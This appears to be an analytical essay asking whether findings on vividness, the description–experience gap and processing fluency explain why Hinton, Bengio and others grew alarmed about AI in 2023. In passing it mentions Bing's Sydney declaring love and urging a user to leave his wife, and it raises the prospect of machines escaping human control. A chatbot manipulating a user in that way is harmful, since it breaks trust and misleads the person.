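In a typical vividness experiment, some people read or hear a vivid version of a message and others get a plain version that makes the same argument. The experimenter then compares how much each group agrees with it. The psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed this research in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola).

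Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, discuss two explanations that defenders of the effect gave for these disappointing results. One is that experimenters had not made their vivid messages vivid enough. But weak materials should only shrink an effect towards zero, and in some experiments the vivid message persuaded people less than the pale one.

The other explanation is that vividness works by catching attention, so it has no effect in a laboratory where people have been told to read the message anyway. Frey and Eagly (1993) tested this in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* by letting people come across a message as if by accident. The vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive. They suggested that colourful language had distracted people from the argument.

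Smith and Shaffer thought the effect of vividness might depend on whether the vivid details fitted the argument. They gave students a warning about smoking, drinking and overeating. In one version, drinkers' slow reactions led to "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while in another their reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students who read the first version, where the images fitted the argument, later recalled 6.5 arguments on average. Those who read the second recalled 4.2, the same as those who read a version without vivid details. The experiment measured memory, not persuasion, and had only about 15 people in each group. Many of the things people found most striking about chatbots, such as Sydney's declaration of love, also have little to do with the argument that a very capable machine would be hard to control. They might hold a person's attention without making that argument more convincing.

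Collins and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the vividness effect might be largely an illusion about what persuades people. In two experiments, which Blondé and Girandola summarise, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but these messages did not change their attitudes more than less vivid ones did. One of the experiments had 33 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the finding is a reason to distrust the popular account of 2023, because someone who reads Roose's transcript may wrongly feel sure that such a conversation would change anyone's mind.

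### The 2016 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments that had randomly assigned people to vivid or pale messages, and found that vividness did have an effect. They expressed its size as $d$, which measures the difference between two groups against the ordinary spread of scores within them:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of vivid group} - \text{average of pale group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

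The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a $d$ of 0.31 is a difference of about six points. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Blondé and Girandola found a $d$ of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions, such as the intention to stop smoking. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.31 means that the average person in the vivid group scored higher than about 62% of the pale group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Their reported total of 7,575 participants is too high because it counts people twice if they were measured on both attitudes and intentions. The individual studies add up to about 5,200.

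There are good reasons to think the true effect is smaller. Removing a handful of studies with extreme results nearly halved the averages, to 0.17 and 0.22, although the effects remained statistically significant and Blondé and Girandola describe their findings as unchanged. They also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the means and standard deviations. This was hard to avoid, since they couldn't calculate effect sizes for those studies, but including them would have lowered the average.

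The average may also be too high because some studies with weak results were never published. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so their results should scatter on both sides of the average. Here they lay mostly on one side, as they would if small studies with weak results were missing. A statistical test for this bias fell just short of significance, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.09. Blondé and Girandola therefore thought the bias unlikely, but results this close to significance do little to rule it out.

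The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. If that pattern extends to AI, vividness should strengthen warnings of catastrophe less than it strengthens advertisements.

Vividness had a larger effect on intentions when the vivid message was a personal story and the pale one was neutral information, which favours the psychological explanation, although only five studies made this comparison. Freling (2014) likewise cites many studies in which anecdotes outweighed statistics, including one in which personal accounts did more than statistics to persuade people to change risky sexual behaviour. A conversation with GPT-4 is in effect an anecdote about AI, so the contrast between it and a paper on scaling laws is closer to the contrast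 between anecdotes and statistics than to the one between colourful and plain wording.

Even so, about four-fifths of the experiments used students, and nearly all the topics were products or health. None asked participants for the probability of an event that had never happened. Someone's attitude towards a brand of soap can change without their learning or being wrong about anything, and it's unclear how such a shift translates into a change in credence.

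### Whether memory carries the effect

Experimenters can also test the availability account by measuring memory. If vivid information affects judgment because it is easier to recall, people who remember it better should also be more affected by it.

Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment by Shedler and Manis (1986) in which photographs improved people's memory for the arguments and also changed their judgments. The statistical analysis indicated that the improvement in memory had not caused the change in judgment. In *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, Sherer and Rogers (1984) tested warnings about problem drinking, varying the three parts of Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness separately. Concrete details were memorable and affected beliefs, while emotionally interesting ones were highly effective at changing people's intentions to protect themselves.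 Memory did not explain these effects either.

Blondé and Girandola, however, found that the effect of vividness was larger in studies whose participants remembered more of the message. This finding rests on eight studies of attitudes and four of intentions, which differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that measures memory and then judgment in the same people.

These experiments measured what people could recall, not how easy recall felt, so they do not rule out an effect of the ease that Schwarz and colleagues studied. They do show that vividness can affect people without working through memory. Roose, for example, may have lost sleep more because the conversation was emotional than because it changed what he could easily imagine.

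### How large a change vividness could explain

Suppose that credences behave like attitudes, and that AI researchers' credences in catastrophe have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. An effect of 0.31 standard deviations would then raise the average credence by just under five points, and an effect of 0.17 by about two and a half. A vivid conversation could plausibly cause a shift of that size, but it would not take a researcher from dismissing the danger to making it the centre of their work.

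An average can hide large changes in a few people, so the experiments can't rule out an unusually strong effect of vividness on Hinton or Hofstadter. But they give no particular reason to expect one. Smith and Shaffer suggest that people who habitually think hard about messages gain less from vividness, because they would study a plain version closely anyway. Most researchers fit that description, although Bengio had studied Russell's argument without feeling its force.

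For vividness to explain Hinton's warnings, its effect would also have to last. Tversky and Kahneman described a temporary rise in how likely accidents seem after someone sees an overturned car, and a driver who slows down after passing one is usually back to normal speed before long. Sherer and Rogers found that emotionally interesting information had more effect after 48 hours than at first, but Hinton was still giving warnings two years after he left Google.

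A small push can have lasting effects if it leads someone to look into a subject they had been avoiding. Vividness may help explain why Bengio began reading more about AI safety in 2023 rather than in 2019.

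## Learning about a risk by experience and by description

Bengio had read Russell's argument at least three years before ChatGPT came out, but his estimates changed only after he had used the program. Psychologists have compared learning about a risk by experience and by description in a long series of experiments, mostly with small gambles for money. Their best-known finding is that people usually give a rare bad outcome less weight after learning about it by experience than after reading the odds. This goes against a general rule that people take a danger seriously only once they have encountered it themselves, although Bengio's case might suggest one.

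### The six gambles

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a computer screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew one random outcome from that button's gamble. These practice draws were free and paid nothing, and students could take as many as they liked before choosing one of the two gambles to play for real money, at two cents a point.

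In the first pair, students chose between an 80% chance of winning 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points. The risky option has the higher expected value, or average winnings over many plays, at 3.2 points (0.8 × 4). Only 36% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 88% of those who had pressed the buttons.

The table gives all six pairs. The percentages are the shares of students who chose the option with the higher expected value.

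| Higher expected value | Lower expected value | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
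| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so each percentage comes from only 25 people, and the difference for the second pair could easily be chance. But all six differences are in the direction we would expect if the students who sampled gave too little weight to the rarest outcome. In the first pair that outcome is winning nothing, so neglecting it makes the gamble look better. The third pair is the most like a catastrophe because the rare outcome is a large loss. Most students who read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid it, while most of those who sampled took the risk.

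Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who read the odds don't necessarily judge them correctly, though. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people who read that an outcome has a small probability tend to choose as if it were more likely. If so, people who had only read about a small chance of an AI catastrophe should have worried too much about it, which makes it hard to explain why the researchers who read Bostrom carried on as before. But Bostrom's readers were assessing an argument and didn't see exact odds, as the students did.

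### Why sampling makes rare events seem rarer

The students who sampled made a median of only 15 draws per pair, or about seven for each option. A rare outcome can easily fail to turn up in so few. If it has probability $p$ on each draw, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ draws is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, worked this out for the last pair in the table. If 100 people each draw eight times from the gamble with a 2.5% chance of 32 points, about 82 of them will see only zeros. Most of those will then choose the other gamble, which is sensible given what they have seen.

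Even people who draw more often are more likely to see too few rare outcomes than too many. If 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, they would see two prizes each on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that 285 of them would see exactly two, 323 would see more and 392 would see fewer. In their experiment, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

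The other cause they proposed was recency, the tendency to give the latest draws more weight than earlier ones. When they split each student's draws into two halves, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so recency usually reduces its influence, but increases it just after the outcome has occurred.

Recency, the tendency to give later draws more weight, may depend on whether people choose when to stop sampling. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found it only in studies that let people stop whenever they liked, not in those where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One possible reason is that people stop when the latest draws seem decisive. Chatbot users also choose when to stop, and someone who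 keeps testing a program until it does something astonishing will end with an unusually impressive draw.

Giving recent draws more weight is a mistake only if the odds stay the same. The gambles behind the buttons never changed, but AI programs improved from year to year, so GPT-4 was a better guide to the programs of 2024 than anything Bengio had built in 2015. A researcher who gave a few weeks in 2023 more weight than a decade of unimpressive programs may have been reasoning well.

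### How much of the gap is sampling error

Later studies found smaller gaps than the original 36 percentage points. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports a pooled average gap of 18.7 points when one option is safe and 7 points when both are risky. These figures come from the 2018 review of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people.

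Fox and Hadar accepted that the two groups in the 2004 experiment had chosen differently but argued that the reason was almost entirely statistical. When they reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true probabilities, most choices fitted prospect theory, about as well as those of the students who read the odds. They also asked 46 students at Ben-Gurion University to sample gambles and then estimate the probabilities. The samples were unrepresentative, but the estimates matched the frequencies in them very closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

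This matters for judging whether the people who changed their minds in 2023 had distorted beliefs, because a person can follow the evidence carefully and still be wrong if the sample was unlucky. But a careful person also allows for how little a small sample shows. Seven draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize will all be blank about 48% of the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$), so seven blanks give little reason to rule the prize out.

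Wulff and colleagues agreed that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials in which people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome. But sampling error does not seem to be the only cause, because studies that reduced or removed it still found an average gap of 14.8 points. The results of those studies ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some of the methods had side effects that make their results hard to interpret.

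Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found that people choose differently when they learn the odds by experience than when they read them, even without rare events. Students chose between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 0 or 40. They gambled more after learning the odds by experience than after reading them, but when the same amounts were losses, they gambled less after experience. The students saw each outcome about half the time, so neither unlucky samples nor the neglect of rare events can explain the result.

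People may also store what they learn by experience in a different form from what they learn by description. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, gave students samples that matched the true odds exactly. Students who had sampled estimated the odds more accurately as counts, such as two times in ten, than as percentages. If that holds outside the laboratory, a percentage is an awkward way to express what someone has learned by experience, which is another reason to be cautious about stated probabilities.

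### Capabilities, warning signs and outcomes

The students who pressed buttons were sampling the outcomes whose probability mattered to them, but people who talked to a chatbot in 2023 were not sampling AI catastrophes, because nobody had experienced one. Nobody could ever learn the probability of human extinction from experience, because anyone still alive has never seen it happen, however likely it was.

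Most of the people who described a change of mind had experienced something a machine could do. Hinton saw PaLM explain a joke, and Bengio saw GPT-4's progress in reasoning. Such a capability may be necessary for a catastrophe, but it also makes the program useful, and seeing it gives little idea of how often it leads to harm.

Roose saw something closer to a warning sign, meaning behaviour that would be dangerous in a more capable system or a less protected setting. A chatbot that urges a user to leave his wife shows that its makers cannot fully control what it writes. This is some evidence about whether they could control a much more powerful program, but Roose did not observe the catastrophe itself. If one conversation in 1,000 produced such behaviour, the chance of human extinction could still be far below or far above one in 1,000.

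Hertwig and Wulff point out that for some risks people have neither experience nor a description of the probabilities. They suggest that researchers in Wuhan may have been in this position when reports of a new disease first appeared, before anyone could test patients or count cases, and they acknowledge that research on the description–experience gap makes no prediction there. AI catastrophe is similar. Bostrom described ways it could happen, but neither he nor anyone else had a record of past cases for estimating the odds. Research on the gap is therefore more useful for understanding how people react to warning signs, which some users see and others do not, than for working out how they should judge the chance of catastrophe.

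### The effect of ordinary use

Taken literally, the research predicts that ordinary use of a chatbot makes most people less worried. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 goes alarmingly wrong, and that each conversation is an independent draw. Both assumptions are for illustration. The chance that someone who holds 200 conversations never sees an alarming one is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

If one conversation in 1,000 is alarming, then of 1,000 people who each hold 200 conversations, about 819 would see no alarming ones, 164 would see one, and 17 would see two or more. If they judged only by what they had seen, most would conclude that alarming conversations never happen. The 164 would put the rate at one in 200, which is five times too high. The average estimate would be about right, but most people would be too calm and a minority too alarmed.

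Among a million such users, about 180,000 would have had an alarming conversation. They have a better story to tell than the rest, and one of them is enough for a newspaper story. Its readers would learn about the rare event by description, and so would tend to give it too much weight. Research on the description-experience gap therefore suggests that reading about Sydney should have worried people more than using Bing did, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that conversation alarmed people whom text had left unmoved. Only surveys can show whether users are calmer than other people.

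Conversations are not independent draws. Roose deliberately pushed Bing towards disturbing subjects, and someone who asks only for recipes could hold thousands of conversations without seeing anything similar. Researchers who looked for failures, as Bengio did, were more likely to see warning signs.

A long run of safe experience can also weaken a warning. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of nearly 800,000 people who live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. They illustrate the residents' confidence with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting the next event from a run of past ones. After $n$ safe days in a row, it puts the chance that the next day will also be safe at

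$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Twenty years is about 7,300 days, which gives a chance above 0.999. The formula doesn't include anything volcanologists know about what is happening under the mountain.

Before 2022, AI researchers were in much the same position. They had read the warnings, but they had also spent thousands of days working with AI programs that were harmless and usually not very good. Until ChatGPT came out, this firsthand experience seems to have reassured Bengio, at least, and to have been part of the reason the written arguments had so little effect on him.

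Experience can have the opposite effect when something goes badly wrong early on. A cat that has sat on a hot stove lid may avoid every stove lid afterwards, and so never learn that most are safe. A user who gives up on chatbots after one menacing conversation would likewise never have the harmless ones that might make it less alarming. But people who carry on often become less afraid. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more cautiously for at least two months after a severe collision and then took more risks again, though still fewer than before the collision.

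### Weber's argument about climate change

Research on climate change offers a more direct defence of the idea that people need to experience a danger before they worry about it. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) tried to explain why most people worried much less about global warming than climate scientists did. Weber, a psychologist who had worked on the six gambles, argued that people act on a risk when they feel worried about it, and that personal exposure to bad consequences produces worry more effectively than statistics do. In 2006 few people had noticed serious effects of warming where they lived. Most people knew of warming only through descriptions of abstract and distant harms, which Weber thought would not cause much fear.

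This seems to conflict with the finding that people give described risks too much weight. Weber accepted that they often do, but added that they sometimes ignore a small described risk, as when people on flood plains fail to buy subsidised insurance. Whether a description frightens people may depend on whether the danger is a kind that causes dread, such as one that is catastrophic and beyond their control.

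Weber's argument about global warming, applied to AI, is a good statement of the psychological explanation for the changed beliefs of 2023. On this account, the written arguments described an abstract and delayed danger, so people accepted or rejected them without feeling much until they had a chatbot to react to. But Weber also noted that familiarity lowers the sense of risk, and that technical experts saw less danger in nuclear power than the public did. By that reasoning, the people who worked with AI every day should have been among the last to worry.

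Later research supports the part of the argument about dread. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Weber (2020) reports that one of her doctoral students asked people to rate a long list of hazards. Extreme weather and natural disasters scored high for dread, but climate change, which makes hurricanes worse, scored far below average.

The evidence that experiencing the weather changes what people believe about the climate is much weaker. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) combined repeated surveys of up to 18,010 German voters with records from 514 weather stations, and found that unusual or extreme local weather did not affect people's awareness of climate change as a political problem. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Peter Howe of Utah State University combined the results of many such studies and found limited and inconsistent effects, mostly on basic awareness.

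The largest study, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025), compared support for climate policies with exposure to extreme weather among 71,922 people in 68 countries. For most types of weather, exposure did not predict support. People who blamed extreme weather on climate change were more likely to support the policies. But this is only a correlation, and what Weber calls "believing is seeing" may help explain it, since people who already favoured action may have been readier to make the connection.

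Weber had already said in a note to the 2006 paper that a hurricane would raise concern about global warming only if people connected the two. Likewise, an impressive answer from GPT-4 should make someone worry about catastrophe only if they connect capable machines with danger, as Bengio and Hinton did.

The comparison with climate is imperfect, though. Hot weeks happen with or without global warming, so a single one should hardly change how likely anyone thinks warming is. But a program that can explain a joke its user has just invented would have been very unlikely if AI were still as weak as Hinton had thought. Someone could reasonably ignore the weather and still change their mind about AI after an hour with a chatbot. The climate studies are better evidence against the idea that experience persuades people simply because it is experience.

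### What a conversation can add

One version of the idea still holds, because experience can convince people that machines have certain abilities even if it doesn't show how probable a catastrophe is. A single example is enough to show that something is possible, but estimating the probability of a rare event takes many observations. Once PaLM had explained Hinton's joke, he no longer had to wonder whether a machine could do that, but no number of such explanations would have shown him how likely machines are to escape human control.

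In the earlier example of the researcher, AI could cause a catastrophe only by first matching human abilities. On that assumption:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{AI matches people}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{AI matches people})$$

Experiencing a capability mainly affects the first term on the right, which limits how far the experience can reasonably change someone's credence in catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 30% chance of matching people, and that catastrophe has a 10% chance of following if it does. Her overall credence in catastrophe is 3%. Even if a conversation made her certain that AI would match people, her credence should rise only to 10%.

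If her estimate rises to 40%, she must also have changed her mind about how dangerous such an AI would be. A warning sign, an argument about control, or evidence that AI will arrive too soon for anyone to make it safe might justify that change. Bengio gave further reasons of this kind. Someone who reports only that a chatbot astonished them has given no such reason for moving from 10% to 40%.

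## Processing fluency: why well-written machine text seems intelligent

ChatGPT astonished people partly because it wrote so well. Ted Lieu made a single request and was surprised by the quality of the paragraph it returned. Good prose can make a program seem more capable than it is, and someone who overestimates today's programs may also expect powerful AI too soon.

People who call a chatbot fluent usually mean that it is eloquent, with grammatical, natural and well-organised sentences. Processing fluency is instead the ease a reader feels in taking something in. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) use the term broadly, for ease in perceiving, understanding, recalling, imagining and deciding, so it covers the ease of recalling assertive acts in the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. Text can be eloquent but hard to process, like a great novel in tiny, faded print, or easy to process without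 being eloquent, like a stop sign.

Machine text can also be eloquent but hard to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that articles by language models were harder to read than articles by people. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) had GPT-4 turn 800 scientific abstracts into short statements for readers outside the field. In this case, GPT-4's statements used more common words and were easier to read than those the scientists had written. The readability of a chatbot's reply seems to depend a good deal on what the user asks for, so research on ease of reading can't explain every reaction to machine prose.

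### Legibility, repetition and belief

The best-known experiment on how ease of reading affects belief varied only the colour of the print. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. The difference was tiny ($d$ of about 0.13), less than half the average effect of vividness on attitudes.

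The effect of visual contrast on belief may not be real. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. Simpler sentences don't make statements much more believable either. The University of Marburg's *New article on the syntactic complexity of truth judgements* (2024) describes three experiments in which people took longer to read complicated versions of trivia statements. The added complexity made no difference to what people believed in the first two experiments and a small difference in the third.

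Repetition has a more reliable effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes the original study by Hasher and colleagues, in which people rated trivia statements over several sessions and gave higher truth ratings to those they had seen before, whether or not the statements were true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for a shortage of small studies with weak results.

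Repeating a statement usually changes belief in it only modestly. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) showed 296 Americans false statements, then asked them to rate these and new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Repetition raised the average rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories. But belief kept rising over as many as 27 repetitions in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), and *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still found an effect after a month.

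Psychologists usually explain this by saying that a repeated statement is easier to process and that people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the connections between ideas in memory, making the statement seem more coherent. If that is right, the effect of repetition, which is the most reliable finding in this research, may not depend only on ease of processing.

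In a 2009 review, the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that the many kinds of processing ease influence judgment in much the same way. Later results make that harder to accept. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition as very robust, but the results for other ways of making statements easier to process, such as visual contrast, as mixed.

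All these experiments measured whether people believed a statement, and neither Bengio nor Hinton came to fear AI because a chatbot had asserted that it was dangerous. Repetition might have affected newspaper readers more, since they could have read the claim that AI might cause human extinction many times in the spring of 2023, but that would be an effect of text rather than conversation.

Researchers who tested the programs also read in a way that offers some protection. According to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, the effect of repetition disappears when people concentrate on accuracy, as Bengio presumably did when he looked for ChatGPT's mistakes.

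### Simple words and judged intelligence

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) examined whether ease of reading makes a writer seem intelligent. He gave 71 Stanford students extracts from applications to study English literature. In one version, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, wherever a longer one existed. In another, he did this to every third such word. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original extracts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

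Swapping in longer words from a thesaurus can make an essay clumsy, so Oppenheimer also tested the reverse. He replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 when they read the simplified version and 4.26 when they read the original. In another experiment, students read the same essay in either an ordinary font or one that was hard to read. They rated its author at 4.50 in the ordinary font and 4.04 in the other. The wording was identical, so this difference, if it is real, must come from how easy the essay was to read.

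The statistics don't support Oppenheimer's description of the effect as "extremely robust". The font result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The paper reports the first experiment's main result as significant at the 0.05 level, but the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.09.

Markowitz's results also fit the theory poorly. He asked 274 people to judge the writers of scientific summaries, some written by GPT-4 and some by the scientists themselves. They thought the writers of GPT-4's simpler versions were more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. Readers may expect clever scientists to be hard to read, although Oppenheimer got the opposite result with a dissertation abstract, which is also scholarly writing. The participants also thought the harder summaries were more likely to have been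 written by AI.

Chatbot users know that they are dealing with a machine, and another of Oppenheimer's experiments suggests that what readers already believe about a writer can affect their judgment more than the wording does. In it, 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in one of two translations. The simpler translation raised their rating of the author's intelligence by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while knowing that the author was Descartes raised it about twice as much, by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

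In the other experiment, he printed an essay on a machine that was low on toner. The 27 students rated the author of the streaky version at 5.0 and the author of the clean version at 4.0. Oppenheimer thinks they could see why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it, and overcorrected. The sample is very small, but if people do overcorrect this way, a researcher who knows that language models learn to write well from enormous amounts of text might dismiss a model's good answers as polish and underestimate it.

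Surprise may matter too. *Relative Processing Fluency* argues that the effects depend less on how easy something is to process than on how easy a person expected it to be. In late 2022 most people expected a chatbot to be clumsy, so ChatGPT should have had an unusually strong effect on them. That effect should have faded as they got used to ChatGPT, so surprise, like vividness, is a poor explanation of Hinton's lasting concern.

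### From good language to good thought

Eloquent text can make a program seem intelligent even if the reader doesn't find it especially easy to read. People who write long, coherent and well-organised answers can nearly always reason, so it is natural to infer that a program that writes such answers can reason too. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls it a fallacy to assume that anything good at language must also be good at thinking.

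"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", or that "a beautiful five days in New York" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people think.

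Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on research into the human brain. A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about someone else's state of mind. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, can still play chess, do arithmetic and handle complicated social situations.

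This evidence shows that people can think without language. The fallacy concerns the reverse, good language without much thought, and early language models are better evidence of that than stroke patients. Mahowald and colleagues show how several programs completed a sentence beginning "The meaning of life is". GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The sentence is grammatical, but it is hard to say what it means.

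They judged that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so that assessment is out of date, but it describes the period when Hinton, Bengio and others changed their minds. The quality of a program's prose was then a poor guide to its other abilities.

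Economists would say that polished prose has become a weaker signal of competence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that such prose used to take education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign that the writer was competent. Once a program can produce it with almost no effort, competent and incompetent sources can look the same.

### How much fluent text should raise a credence

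Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.3 that an unknown writer can reason, and that writers who can reason produce fluent (here meaning eloquent) text 95% of the time. Suppose too that writers who can't reason produce it only 10% of the time, as might be true among people. All these figures are invented. On seeing a fluent text, the reader's credence should become

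$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.10 \times 0.7} \approx 0.80$$

Now suppose the writer is a machine, and that machines unable to reason still write fluently 80% of the time. Of 1,000 machines, 300 can reason, and 285 of those write fluently. Of the 700 that can't reason, 560 write fluently. So 285 of the 845 fluent machines can reason, and reading fluent text should raise the reader's estimate that the machine can reason only slightly, from 30% to about 34%.

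A reader who applies the human figure to a machine will end at 80% instead of 34%. This would be the kind of distortion that the psychological explanation requires, and the reader could make the mistake while reasoning carefully, just by using a rule that had always worked before.

The 80% figure is debatable because it depends on what counts as fluent. A machine that can't reason may easily produce grammatical sentences, as GPT-2 did, but it should be much less able to sustain a coherent argument for several pages on an unusual subject. Mahowald and colleagues themselves say that people convey so much of their knowledge and reasoning through language that a program can learn some non-linguistic abilities from text. Long, coherent answers are therefore better evidence of reasoning than correct grammar is, though the fallacy lies in treating them as proof.

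### Experiments on machine text

Readers can't reliably tell machine prose from human prose. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts, including texts from six families of language models. Participants could not tell machine texts from human ones, whatever the size or family of the model. If small models pass as human as easily as large ones, the quality of the prose is a poor guide to which model is more capable.

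People's ideas about what machine writing looks like are often wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues studied short self-introductions written by people or by a program posing as a person. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though most such features were just as common in the machine's texts. A program could exploit these cues to produce text that seemed "more human than human". The researchers concluded that a machine's text can become more humanlike without the machine becoming more intelligent.

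*LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers could not identify machine-written scientific abstracts. They associated engaging and concise writing with people, and clear and comprehensive writing with machines. Their trust in an abstract did not vary significantly with who they thought had written it.

These studies support the assumption that machines write fluently, but they don't show that readers overrate a machine's intelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Roose all knew they were testing a program. In the more relevant experiments, people judge answers they know come from a machine.

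In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 participants 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

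The explanations gave participants little help in telling good answers from bad. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

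In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest replies had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

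This is good evidence that people overrate machine text, but not direct evidence about processing fluency. Long explanations take more effort to read than short ones, so if ease of reading were responsible, the short ones should have received higher ratings. Participants probably took the extra detail as a sign of knowledge, which is closer to the inference from language to thought. They also paid attention to what the text said, and rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than confident ones.

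Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to judge true and fabricated summaries that were equally polished. Without help, participants gave the fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They could easily tell the two apart when an interface showed how much evidence supported each text, but the researchers had set the display to be right every time. The experiment suggests that people can't detect falsehood in polished prose just by reading it, but it can't show that polish made them more trusting, because every summary was polished.

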